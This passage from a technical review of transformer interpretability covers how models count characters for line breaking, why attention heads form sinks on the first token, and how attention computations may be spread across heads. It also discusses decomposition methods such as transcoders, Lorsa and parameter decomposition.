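They did this in three early layers at "called" and made a matching change at the token before it. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Editing the two-dimensional estimate of the remaining space in a similar way also controlled the prediction.

Replacing one average with another keeps the vector close to the curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) shows why this can matter, using concepts such as the days of the week. Moving a model's internal vector along the curve for the days shifted its predictions from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday, while a straight path made them jump between days that aren't adjacent.

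These edits in Claude changed the count and the remaining space, but not the rotation that connects them. The evidence for the rotation comes from the weights and from where the boundary heads attend.

Some of the heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in a git diff (a listing of changes to a program's code), where it can make sense to start counting from the marker. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended to "@@" as well as to the line break, and the model no longer predicted the next break reliably.

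The researchers then inserted 180 other pairs of characters at the same places. Without an insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79, and the line break usually remained the top prediction after one. A few pairs lowered the probability substantially, and most of these were also common in code, such as ">>" and "}}". Pairs that drew more attention away from earlier line breaks tended to lower the probability more. This supports the account of how the heads count, but it is a correlation from a single prompt, and the inserted characters could have affected the prediction in other ways.

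### Character counts in open models

Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, repeated part of the study in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how often each model's top prediction was a line break where one belonged. They also trained a linear probe for the count at every layer. The table gives results for four models:

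| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Pythia-410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Pythia-160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |

Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The largest GPT-2 model got only 19.7% of the breaks right, far fewer than the much smaller Pythia-410M. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training data matters more, but they didn't test this. A model also doesn't necessarily predict breaks well just because a probe can read the count from it. The probe did slightly better in Pythia-160M than in Pythia-410M, but Pythia-160M predicted far fewer breaks.

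Most of the models had a smooth curve like Claude's, and features that peak at particular counts. But the count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and three dimensions usually captured at least 94% of the variance. These differences from Claude may partly come from the test. Every document had the same width, so the count also determined how much space remained, and a probe could succeed in a later layer by reading the remaining space instead. The curves in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B completed a full turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of a line. Tests with other widths would show whether that is a coincidence.

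Sinii and Balagansky found evidence that other models also represent the count as a curve. But they didn't examine individual heads or change any internal values, so their results don't show that those models use rotation to compare the count with the line width.

#### Other ordered quantities

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar geometry in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four other tasks. The tasks involved the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column of a table cell, and the size of a number.

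For bracket depth and table columns, one dimension captured more than 90% of the variance between the averages. Indentation needed two or three dimensions, and the size of a number needed four or five, with no clear order among its averages. Bassi and Tomar suggest that the simplest geometry appears when the model can get the quantity from the token itself, without combining information from several positions. The bracket result is weak evidence for this because, in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical and only depth 0 differed clearly. The single dimension may therefore mostly separate "no brackets" from "some brackets".

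They also measured how much each head's query matrix rearranges these averages. Their twist score is 1 minus the correlation between the distances separating the averages before and after multiplication by the matrix. For indentation, the highest score was 0.803 in Qwen, compared with 0.214 and 0.331 in the Gemma models, and Qwen's high-scoring heads kept the levels in order. For the size of numbers, Qwen's highest score was 0.724, but the order was mostly lost. A high score therefore doesn't by itself mean that a head is computing with the quantity.

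A low twist score doesn't rule out a boundary head either. A pure rotation leaves all distances unchanged, so the head in the rotation example would score 0. The score also uses only queries, but a boundary head compares a query with a key. To find such heads in an open model, researchers would need to compare two quantities through both matrices, as Gurnee and colleagues did with the count and the width.

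Bassi and Tomar also replaced the three main directions for each quantity with those from a token that had a different value. In Qwen, this lowered a probe's accuracy on indentation from 90% to 38%, while replacing random directions had almost no effect. This locates the information the probe uses, but Bassi and Tomar didn't test whether the model's own predictions depend on it.

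## Why heads attend to the first token

In the simplest version of a counting head, the line break receives whatever attention the other tokens don't receive and adds nothing to the output. Many heads, including induction heads that find no match, use the first token of a text in the same way. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

*From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) count a head as having a sink if it gives the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads meet this definition on ordinary text and 91% do on strings of random tokens, so the sink depends little on what the first token is.

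### Why a head needs somewhere to attend

Because the softmax weights must sum to 1, a head with nothing useful to move can't give every token a weight of zero. If all its scores are equal, it writes the average of all the values, which is usually not zero. It can write almost nothing by giving most of its weight to a token whose value is close to zero.

Suppose a head can attend to ten tokens. The first has a score of 6 and a value of $(0.02, 0.01)$. The other nine each have a score of 0 and a value of $(1, 1)$. Since $e^6 = 403.4$, the first token receives $403.4/412.4 = 0.9782$ of the weight, and the mixture is

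$$0.9782\,(0.02,\ 0.01) + 0.0218\,(1,\ 1) = (0.041,\ 0.032)$$

Without the first token, the mixture would be $(1, 1)$, which is about 27 times as long. The head can still respond to a relevant token. If one of the nine tokens scores 10 instead of 0, it receives 98% of the weight. The sink's score therefore works as a threshold that other tokens' scores have to exceed.

The first token suits this role because the causal mask lets every position attend to it. Diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, have sinks in other places. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that these sinks move around and often fall on mask tokens or white space.

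### What fails when the first tokens are dropped

In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) came across sinks while trying to run models on very long texts. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so an obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones. The researchers measured how this affected perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

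On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their content. The example above suggests that the model fails without the sink because heads that had been writing almost nothing start adding full-sized averages of irrelevant values.

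Some models fail less badly. Pythia-12B's perplexity rose from about 12 to 22, and Falcon-7B's from 12 to 18. Keeping four initial tokens instead of one lowered Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 11.88 to 9.59. Xiao and colleagues suspected that models spread the sink over several tokens when their training texts don't all start with the same token. To test this, they trained a small model with a special learned token at the start of every text, and found that keeping that one token was enough.

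### How the first token becomes a sink

The first token can act as a sink only if its key matches almost any query. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) linked this to a few enormous numbers in the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, two coordinates average about 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token, while a typical entry is around 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in an early layer and stay nearly constant until the last few layers. They are always in the same two coordinates, even though individual coordinates usually have no special meaning.

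Normalisation then gives the heads almost the same input whatever the first token is. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, and normalisation divides them by their root mean square, which is about 46 at the first token. The two large entries become 55 and −33, and a typical entry shrinks to 0.004. The first token's key and value therefore depend almost entirely on those two large entries, which are nearly constant.

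Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs these numbers. Setting four of them to zero in one layer lowered average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual averages changed almost nothing. The model therefore depends on these numbers, even though they carry no information about the text. The sink tokens also contributed nearly the same vector at every position, so a head that attends to a sink may still add a small constant, as a bias term does.

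Several later papers explain where the large numbers come from. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the first attention layer marks the first token as different from the rest, and that a few neurons then give it its large norm. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the numbers to a few early MLPs whose output grows with the square of their input along one direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a single coordinate of such an MLP's input controls whether the large numbers appear.

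Texts that repeat a single token suggest how the first attention layer can tell which token is first. The first token can attend only to itself, so each head's mixture there is that token's own value. If every token is the same, the mixture is the same at every position and no longer distinguishes the first token. Gu and colleagues proved that in rotary models all positions then have identical vectors. They all have massive activations, so no single token stands out as the sink. As expected, the share of heads with a first-token sink in Llama 3 8B, a rotary model, fell from 99% to zero on such texts. In GPT-2 XL, which adds position information to its embeddings, it fell only from 77% to 62%.

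There is also direct evidence that massive activations cause sinks. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the first MLP's output at the start token in Llama 3 8B. The massive activation didn't form, and the share of heads with sinks dropped from at least 85% to zero. However, other experiments show that a model trained differently can have sinks without such large activations.

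### Which training choices produce sinks

Gu and colleagues trained many small Llama-style models, each with about 60 million parameters not counting embeddings, and changed one thing at a time. In the standard version, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 training steps. The table shows how many heads had a first-token sink at the end of training.

| Training setup | Heads with a first-token sink |
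|---|---|
| Standard, with weight decay 0.1 | 18.2% |
| No weight decay | 15.2% |
| Weight decay 0.5 | 41.1% |
| Weight decay 5.0 | 0.01% |
| No position encoding | 20.4% |
| Random tokens in the first two positions | 2.0% |

Moderate weight decay, a penalty on large weights, encouraged sinks, but at 5.0 the model barely learned to predict text. Sinks were also weaker with low learning rates and disappeared with too little training data, so they seem to form only in models that have learned reasonably well.

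Changing the training data can move the sink. When the first two tokens of every training text were random, the sink usually formed on the second token. When Gu and colleagues put the same fixed token in the second or third position of every text, the sink formed there. The first position is therefore convenient, and the sink usually forms there during training, but the architecture doesn't require it.

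In the Pythia models, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sinks and massive activations appeared together by about step 1,000 of 143,000. Induction heads appear at around the same time. Sinks and induction heads could be related, since an induction head must attend somewhere when there is no match. But the researchers compared only a few checkpoints, too few to show whether one came first.

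### Sinks as a brake on mixing

Softmax explains why a head might need a sink, but not why so many heads in a large model write almost nothing so much of the time. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero et al., 2025) argues that sinks keep the model from mixing its tokens too much. If attention moved one token's vector halfway towards another's in every layer, the difference between them would halve each time, leaving less than a thousandth of it after ten layers. Real models have residual connections and MLPs that counteract this, but too much mixing could still blur the differences between tokens.

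Barbero and colleagues measure mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. They prove an upper bound on this effect:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial x_j^{(L)}}{\partial x_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j} \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(2)} \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

$C$ limits how much any layer can amplify a change. Each path goes from token $i$ to token $j$ in $L$ steps, one per layer, and can stay at the same token for some of them. Each $\bar{A}$ is the attention weight for one step, summed over the heads, plus a term for staying in place. If three steps between different tokens each have a weight of 0.2, their product is 0.008, but if a sink lowers each weight to 0.02, the product falls to 0.000008. The bound treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it ignores that changing a token can also change where later heads attend.

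Their experiments support this. When they changed a single word in Gemma 7B's input, such as "greatest" to "best", the effect spread much further through the layers if they had removed the special token that marks the beginning of the text. But removing this token may also damage the model in other ways. In small models that always had it in first position during training, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

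Barbero and colleagues also expected more sinks in models trained on longer texts, and found them. Small models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost none, while those trained on longer stretches had many, although their losses were similar. Sinks were also more common in larger models. With a stricter threshold of 80% of a head's attention, 46% of heads had a sink in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

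### Where the two accounts differ

In both accounts, a head attends to the sink to write very little. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plotted, the apostrophe had the largest value vector and the start token had the smallest. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) gives a formal argument that softmax models need sinks for tasks like this, in which they must respond only to a trigger.

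The accounts differ on why the head writes so little. In the idle-head account, the text contains nothing for that head to move. In the mixing account, limiting how much information the heads move is useful in itself because it keeps the tokens distinct across many layers.

The evidence on text length and model size fits both explanations. Longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens, so an idle head needs a stronger sink. With 2,000 other tokens in the earlier example instead of nine, a sink with a score of 6 would receive only 17% of the weight. Larger models have more heads, which may be more specialised and so have less to do on each token.

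Some researchers think that sinks hold useful information. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes the sink in this view as a staging area, where the model stores information for later use. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis that makes a similar case for models that process both images and text. In an ordinary language model, though, the causal mask stops the first token from receiving information from later tokens, so it can't store anything about the rest of the text. A staging area for that information would have to be at a later position.

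### Giving heads another way to write nothing

If heads use sinks because they have no other way to write nothing, giving them another way should make the sinks disappear. Gu and colleagues tested this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight between 0 and 1 without making the weights sum to 1. The share of heads with a sink fell from 18% to 0.4%, and the loss was slightly lower. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1, the share rose to 30%. The sinks therefore seem to depend on the requirement that the weights sum to 1. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the sigmoid also almost eliminated sinks, but the loss was slightly higher.

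In another version, they kept the softmax but gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. 73% of heads used this extra key as a sink, and none used the first token. When the extra value was a fixed vector with a large norm, the heads mostly stopped using the extra key and went back to the first token. This is good evidence that heads use a key as a sink because its value adds so little to their output. In a similar experiment, Sun and colleagues gave a small GPT-2 model extra learned keys and values. It performed as well as the standard model and had no massive activations.

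#### An extra term in the denominator

OpenAI built a similar option into gpt-oss, a pair of models with 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the denominator of the softmax, which lets a head attend to no token at all. For head $h$, the weights become

$$A_{ds} = \frac{e^{\text{score}_{ds}}}{e^{b_h} + \sum_{t \le d} e^{\text{score}_{dt}}}$$

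The extra term takes part of the total weight and, as *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, the model discards that part without rescaling the rest. The absolute size of the scores now matters as well as the differences between them. With $b_h = 0$, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the three tokens a combined 92% of the weight, while scores of −3, −4 and −5 give them 7%.

Even so, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found first-token sinks in gpt-oss, especially in the middle layers. They suggest that the model still needs the first token to add a constant vector, because the extra term has no value of its own. This would fit the idea that sinks act as biases, but the extra keys in Gu and colleagues' models had no values either, and those models had no first-token sinks. It may matter more that how well an extra key matches depends on the query, so a head can attend to it for one token and not for the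 next, while $b_h$ in gpt-oss is the same for every token. The models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

#### Gates on the output

A gate is a more flexible way to turn a head off. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's mixture by numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the token that is reading:

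$$h_d = W_O\Big(\sigma(W_G\, x_d) \odot \sum_s A_{ds} W_V x_s\Big)$$

Here $W_G$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. If the gate is near zero, the head writes almost nothing, wherever it attends. Qiu and colleagues compared several versions in a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active on each token:

| Version | Attention on the first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
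|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| Separate gate for every entry of a head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| One gate for each head | 7.3% | 98 | 5.79 |
| Same gates shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.80 |
| Gate on the values, set by the source token | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| Gate that ignores the input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.90 |

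The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate and the gate depends on the attending token. The gate in the last row serves as a control. It changes the head's output in much the same way but can never shut it off, and the sink stays almost as strong as before. These results support the idea that heads use sinks as an off switch.

Every gate lowered the perplexity, including those that left strong sinks, so removing sinks can't be the only reason gates help. Qiu and colleagues think the added nonlinearity also matters. The gate on the values reduced the largest activations by almost 90%, but the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for sinks, even though removing them from Llama 3 8B after training eliminated its sinks. A model trained without massive activations may form sinks another way.

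Large activations can also make calculations fail. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that those in Gemma 3 can exceed the largest number that a common 16-bit format can store. Smaller activations may be one reason Qiu and colleagues' gated models trained more stably. When they extended the context to 128,000 tokens, their gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark, compared with 31.7 for the ungated one. Before this extension, the two had scored about the same at 32,000 tokens, so sinks don't seem to do much harm at lengths the model has trained on.

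Gates are consistent with both the idle-head and mixing accounts, because a closed gate leaves a head idle and also stops it from mixing tokens. A more informative test would be to measure whether gates close more often in deeper models or on longer texts, as the mixing account predicts.

Softmax may not explain every sink either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Mamba, a model that carries information forward in a running state and has no softmax attention. The researchers rewrote Mamba's computation as if it used attention weights, and the first token received the largest share of the weight, especially in the last layers. Mamba doesn't compute these weights itself, so the pattern may have a different cause from sinks in transformers.

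### Reading attention maps that contain sinks

When an attention map shows a head putting most of its weight on the first token at some positions, the head is usually doing very little at those positions. The first token isn't necessarily important to the model's answer, and the head may still be useful on other text. The apostrophe head in Gemma, for example, would look idle on any text without apostrophes. An average over many heads or texts is even harder to interpret, because attention to the sink at the first token can make up half of it and hide the cases where a head is active.

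Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 can also mislead. If a head gives 97% of its attention to the sink and 2% to the word "bank", rescaling makes "bank" appear to receive two thirds of the attention, although the head takes little information from it. Elhage and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting each weight multiplied by the length of its value vector. Running the model again without the first token can turn idle heads on, so it does not solve the problem.

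Sinks can also form on other tokens. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break also has massive activations, and in Mixtral-8x7B so do some words such as "and" and "of". But strong attention to a line break can also be useful, as it is for the heads in Claude that track line width. To tell these cases apart, researchers can check whether the head's output changes with the text. A sink contributes almost the same small vector every time, while the output of a head that tracks line width has to vary with the width.

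The constant vector also affects ablation experiments. Setting a head's output to zero removes this constant along with any information the head moves, so the model may get worse even on texts where the head is idle. Replacing the output with its average keeps the constant and gives a fairer test.

Newer architectures change what an attention map shows. In gpt-oss, the weights on the tokens can add up to much less than 1, so a map that rescales them to sum to 1 would hide how inactive a head is. In a model with output gates, removing the sink makes the pattern look cleaner, but a head can give 90% of its attention to a relevant word and still write almost nothing because its gate is closed. Researchers therefore have to check the gate's value as well as the map.

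## Computations spread across several heads

An attention map shows only one head, so it can miss a computation that several heads share. Claude's boundary heads are a mild case, since no single one of them gives an accurate estimate of the space left on a line. The stronger hypothesis of attention superposition is that each of a model's basic attention behaviours is spread over several heads, and each head takes part in several behaviours. If this is common, many descriptions of single heads describe a mixture of parts of different behaviours.

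### What would count as superposition

The idea is borrowed from neurons and the residual stream, where a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. In January 2024, Anthropic built a toy model to show how heads might do the same. It starts with five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern $P_i$ and OV matrix $O_i$, and squeezes them into two heads. Each head $h$ is a mixture of all five, with the same mixing weights for both halves:

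$$A^h = \sum_i m_{hi}\, P_i, \qquad W^h_{OV} = \sum_j m_{hj}\, O_j$$

Write $m_i$ for the pair of weights that feature $i$ has in the two heads. Adding up the heads' outputs gives

$$\sum_h \sum_s A^h_{ds} W^h_{OV} x_s = \sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j) \sum_s P_{i,ds}\, O_j\, x_s$$

Ideally $m_i \cdot m_j$ would be 1 when $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, so that each pattern moved only its own information. But five vectors in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they were evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours would have a dot product of 0.31 and the other pairs −0.81, so each pattern would also move some of the wrong information. This does little harm if the patterns and OV matrices are mostly zeros, because the unwanted terms are then usually zero. The trained toy model arranged its features in a geometry like the one known from superposed neurons, but mostly did not do so when the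 OV matrices were dense.

The same algebra shows that behaviours can share heads without being in superposition. Suppose two behaviours are spread across two heads, with $m_1 = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $m_2 = (-0.71, 0.71)$. Both heads take part in both behaviours, but the dot product is zero, so the behaviours don't interfere. A rotation would assign each behaviour to its own head. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* makes this distinction for neurons, which can respond to several features even when the features' directions are perpendicular.

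The toy model also mixes attention patterns linearly, which real heads can't do because each computes its pattern through its own softmax. Toy examples are also easy to misread. In an earlier one from Anthropic, a model seemed to need interfering heads to learn a set of skip-trigrams. In the discussion of a follow-up post, *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a reader objected that two heads with clear functions can do that task perfectly, one copying tokens and the other suppressing copies. On this view, the example showed an algorithm that nobody had recognised rather than superposition.

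Luger and colleagues want to find a behaviour in a real model that is hard to make out in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. They don't count the line-breaking heads in Claude as an example, because each of those can be understood separately. They would also like to find a behaviour that comes from the weak attention of many heads, all of which seem to do something else when they attend strongly.

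Finding many heads of one kind doesn't show that they share a computation. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) labels ten heads in GPT-2 small, spread over five layers, as previous-token heads. They may be working together on one computation, or each may be doing the same thing for a different purpose.

### Features that several heads can move

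Jermyn and colleagues tested the hypothesis on a language model with a tool they call the multi-token transcoder. It imitates an attention layer instead of an MLP, in three steps. An encoder reads the residual stream at every source position and computes the strength $a_i(x_s)$ of each feature. An attention step then carries those strengths to later positions. Finally, a decoder writes each feature's direction $f_i$ there:

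$$h_d \approx b + \sum_i f_i \sum_s \Big(\sum_h \ell_{ih} A^h_{ds}\Big)\, a_i(x_s)$$

The patterns $A^h$ come from the original model. Training sets the weights $\ell_{ih}$, which are fixed for each feature and determine how much of it passes through each head. The weights can be negative, so a feature's combined pattern can be one that no single head has. Suppose one head puts 0.6 of its attention on a name and 0.4 on a comma, and another puts 0.4 on the comma and 0.6 on the first token. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves 0.6 on the name, 0 on the comma and −0.6 on the first token. If the feature is inactive at the first token, only the name contributes.

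The researchers trained single-layer transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable patterns, including one that attended to whatever broke a regularity, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. The induction features passed mainly through heads already known to do induction.

Jermyn and colleagues measured how much the sharing mattered by training a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same reconstruction error. Its features were also harder to interpret and more often connected tokens with no apparent relation.

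This result is good evidence that single heads are poor units for describing an attention layer, but weaker evidence for superposition in the strict sense. For example, if three heads all read the previous token and write partly along the same direction, one shared feature could describe them, while a description by single heads would need three. The layer would still have only one behaviour, with three heads to implement it. Jermyn and colleagues treated the result as a moderate reason to believe the superposition hypothesis.

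They also found signs of sharing between layers. An SAE trained jointly on the heads' values in layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They chose those layers for having the clearest induction heads, so the reduction may come partly from the two layers moving much the same information.

A multi-token transcoder takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it can't explain why the heads attend where they do. Jermyn and colleagues had first tried a more ambitious replacement layer, with many simple heads that computed their own patterns. A few of those heads had recognisable functions, but the layer was difficult to train and the results stayed messy.

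### Thousands of small heads

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a replacement layer of this kind, using a method they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small units replace the 12 heads in each layer, and only the 64 most active units produce output at a given token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads in each layer, with 128 active at a time.

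Each unit $u$ reads one direction $w_u$ and writes one direction $o_u$, so a single number describes its activity at a position:

$$z^u_d = \sum_s A^u_{ds}\,(w_u \cdot x_s), \qquad h_d \approx \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^u_d\; o_u$$

The sum for $z^u_d$ has one term per earlier token, which shows where the activity came from. The attention patterns $A^u$ are new and are trained together with everything else to reproduce the original layer's output.

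Some of the units are much more specific than ordinary heads. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama move information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits from 4 to 6, and the third to last digits from 6 to 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

He and colleagues then calculated how much each original head contributed to each unit in Pythia, and counted how many heads it took to reach 90% of the total. About half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. Elsewhere the paper gives the share of units that span several heads as about 25%, without explaining the difference. In one case, a unit that handles induction for the word "you" drew almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7. This doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' test, because both are induction heads and each can already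 be seen doing alone what they do together.

The replacement also left about 11% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained in one set of experiments, and most of its units never became active. He and colleagues looked for pairs of units in different layers that build on each other, as previous-token and induction heads do, but did not find any.

### Why copying comes apart

A unit that writes only one direction suits a narrow job, such as completing one phrase. It suits copying badly. An induction head has to be able to copy almost any token, so its OV circuit must carry many directions at once. If a head copies along 50 perpendicular directions, then

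$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=1}^{50} u_k u_k^\top$$

and a method with one-dimensional outputs has to represent it as 50 or more separate units. He and colleagues' list of units shows this happening. It has one for induction on last names, another for abbreviations, another for Italian text and one just for the token "ve".

Luger and colleagues point out that multi-token transcoders and SAEs trained on attention outputs can also separate unrelated behaviours that share a head, and group together the parts of a behaviour that several heads share. But these methods also break copying and succession into many pieces, although each might be better understood as one behaviour.

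Regrouping the pieces isn't straightforward. Jermyn and colleagues clustered their features by which heads they passed through, and found that cluster sizes varied smoothly over a wide range, with no gap between small behaviours and large ones. They had expected many small clusters for phrase completion and a few large ones for copying.

The QK circuit is even harder to reduce. If it uses only one direction for the destination token and one for the source, the attention score is $(a \cdot x_d)(b \cdot x_s)$. All queries with positive $a \cdot x_d$ then rank the sources in the same order, and those with negative $a \cdot x_d$ rank them in reverse, so at most two sources can ever come first. This rules out induction with even three words, such as "Harry", "Mary" and "Sally", because each must attend most strongly to a different match. He and colleagues saw the effect in training, where performance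 dropped badly when they gave the units fewer query and key dimensions than the original heads. They kept the full number and, to save parameters, made units share query and key matrices, in groups of 64 for Pythia. The sharing leaves some doubt about whether a unit can be understood apart from its group.

Splitting a complex QK circuit among several simple heads doesn't help, because each head has its own softmax. Suppose a head attends to tokens with two properties, each of which adds 3 to a token's attention score. Token A has both properties, while B and C have one each. In a single head, the scores are 6, 3 and 3, and A gets 91% of the attention. With one head per property, the scores are 3, 3 and 0 in the first head and 3, 0 and 3 in the second, and A gets only 49% in each.

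Some attention behaviours may not break down into simple pieces, even once researchers have found the right unit. Luger and colleagues hope that most need only two to six dimensions, a range in which researchers have interpreted features before. Others may need nearly as many dimensions as a whole head has. They suggest the answer-selection head in Claude as a possible example, though they don't know whether other heads are involved.

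### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, avoid the softmax problem by leaving the layer in place and dividing its weights. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), appears in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes every weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

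Part $c$ reads from the direction $v_c$ and writes to the direction $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns. Many different sets of parts can add up to the same matrix, so training is set up to minimize the number of parts needed for each token.

A second network predicts how much each part matters at each token. Its output $g_c$ lies between 0, meaning that the part can go, and 1, meaning that it must stay. To check the prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues run the model with altered weights,

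$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top + m_\Delta \Delta, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1, \qquad 0 \le m_\Delta \le 1$$

and measure how far its predictions move, using KL divergence. A part with $g_c = 1$ stays whole. One with $g_c = 0$ may be kept, removed or reduced to any fraction, and the predictions should hardly change whatever combination is chosen.

Training can't cover every combination of multipliers, so it uses two kinds of sample. Some multipliers are random. Others are adversarial, meaning that an optimiser adjusts them step by step to do as much damage as it can within the permitted range. Without the adversarial multipliers, training could miss parts that cancel each other out. For example, if one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unneeded parts together would pass, even though removing just one of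 them shifts the logit by 3.

The strict test also rules out a decomposition that only memorises. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text, tuned to reproduce the model's output on that text and marked as unimportant everywhere else. The predictions would be perfect with only the "important" part switched on, but would fail once some of the other parts were switched on too.

The training loss has five terms. Two penalise changed predictions under random and adversarial multipliers. A third penalises large values of $g_c$, a fourth penalises parts that matter on many tokens, and the last keeps the remainder $\Delta$ small.

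Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer. They excluded the embeddings, leaving about 28 million parameters in 24 matrices. Around 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and a typical token needs 205 of them. Running the model with only the needed parts raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training compute. This is a sizeable loss of ability, so the selected parts are a simplified version of the model.

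The decomposition is also less robust than its training objective requires. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps. For comparison, setting all the weight matrices to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts therefore matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is the right goal, because an adversarial search can exploit tiny accidental effects that would never otherwise combine. But they expect much better results are possible.

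#### Splitting the QK circuit into pairs of parts

A layer's query matrix is the query matrices of all its heads stacked on top of each other. When VPD splits the stacked matrix, each part therefore has one reading direction $v_c$ for the whole layer, and a writing vector that divides into one slice $u_c^h$ per head. The same goes for keys. For head $h$,

$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_{Q,c}^h\, v_{Q,c}^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_{c'} u_{K,c'}^h\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

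(leaving out the remainders), and multiplying the two gives

$$W_{QK}^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h = \sum_{c,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{h\top} u_{K,c'}^h\big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

The expression in brackets is a single number, the strength with which query part $c$ and key part $c'$ interact in that head. The model uses rotary position encoding, so this number also depends on distance. Up to the usual constant, the attention score becomes

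$$\text{score}^h_{ds} = \sum_{c,c'} (v_{Q,c} \cdot x_d)\,\big(u_{Q,c}^{h\top} R_{s-d}\, u_{K,c'}^h\big)\,(v_{K,c'} \cdot x_s)$$

These pairs are parts of the weights, so they are the same on every prompt, whereas QK attribution gives a similar list of pairs of features active on one prompt. The pairs' contributions are added together before the softmax, so a head can combine as many pairs as needed.

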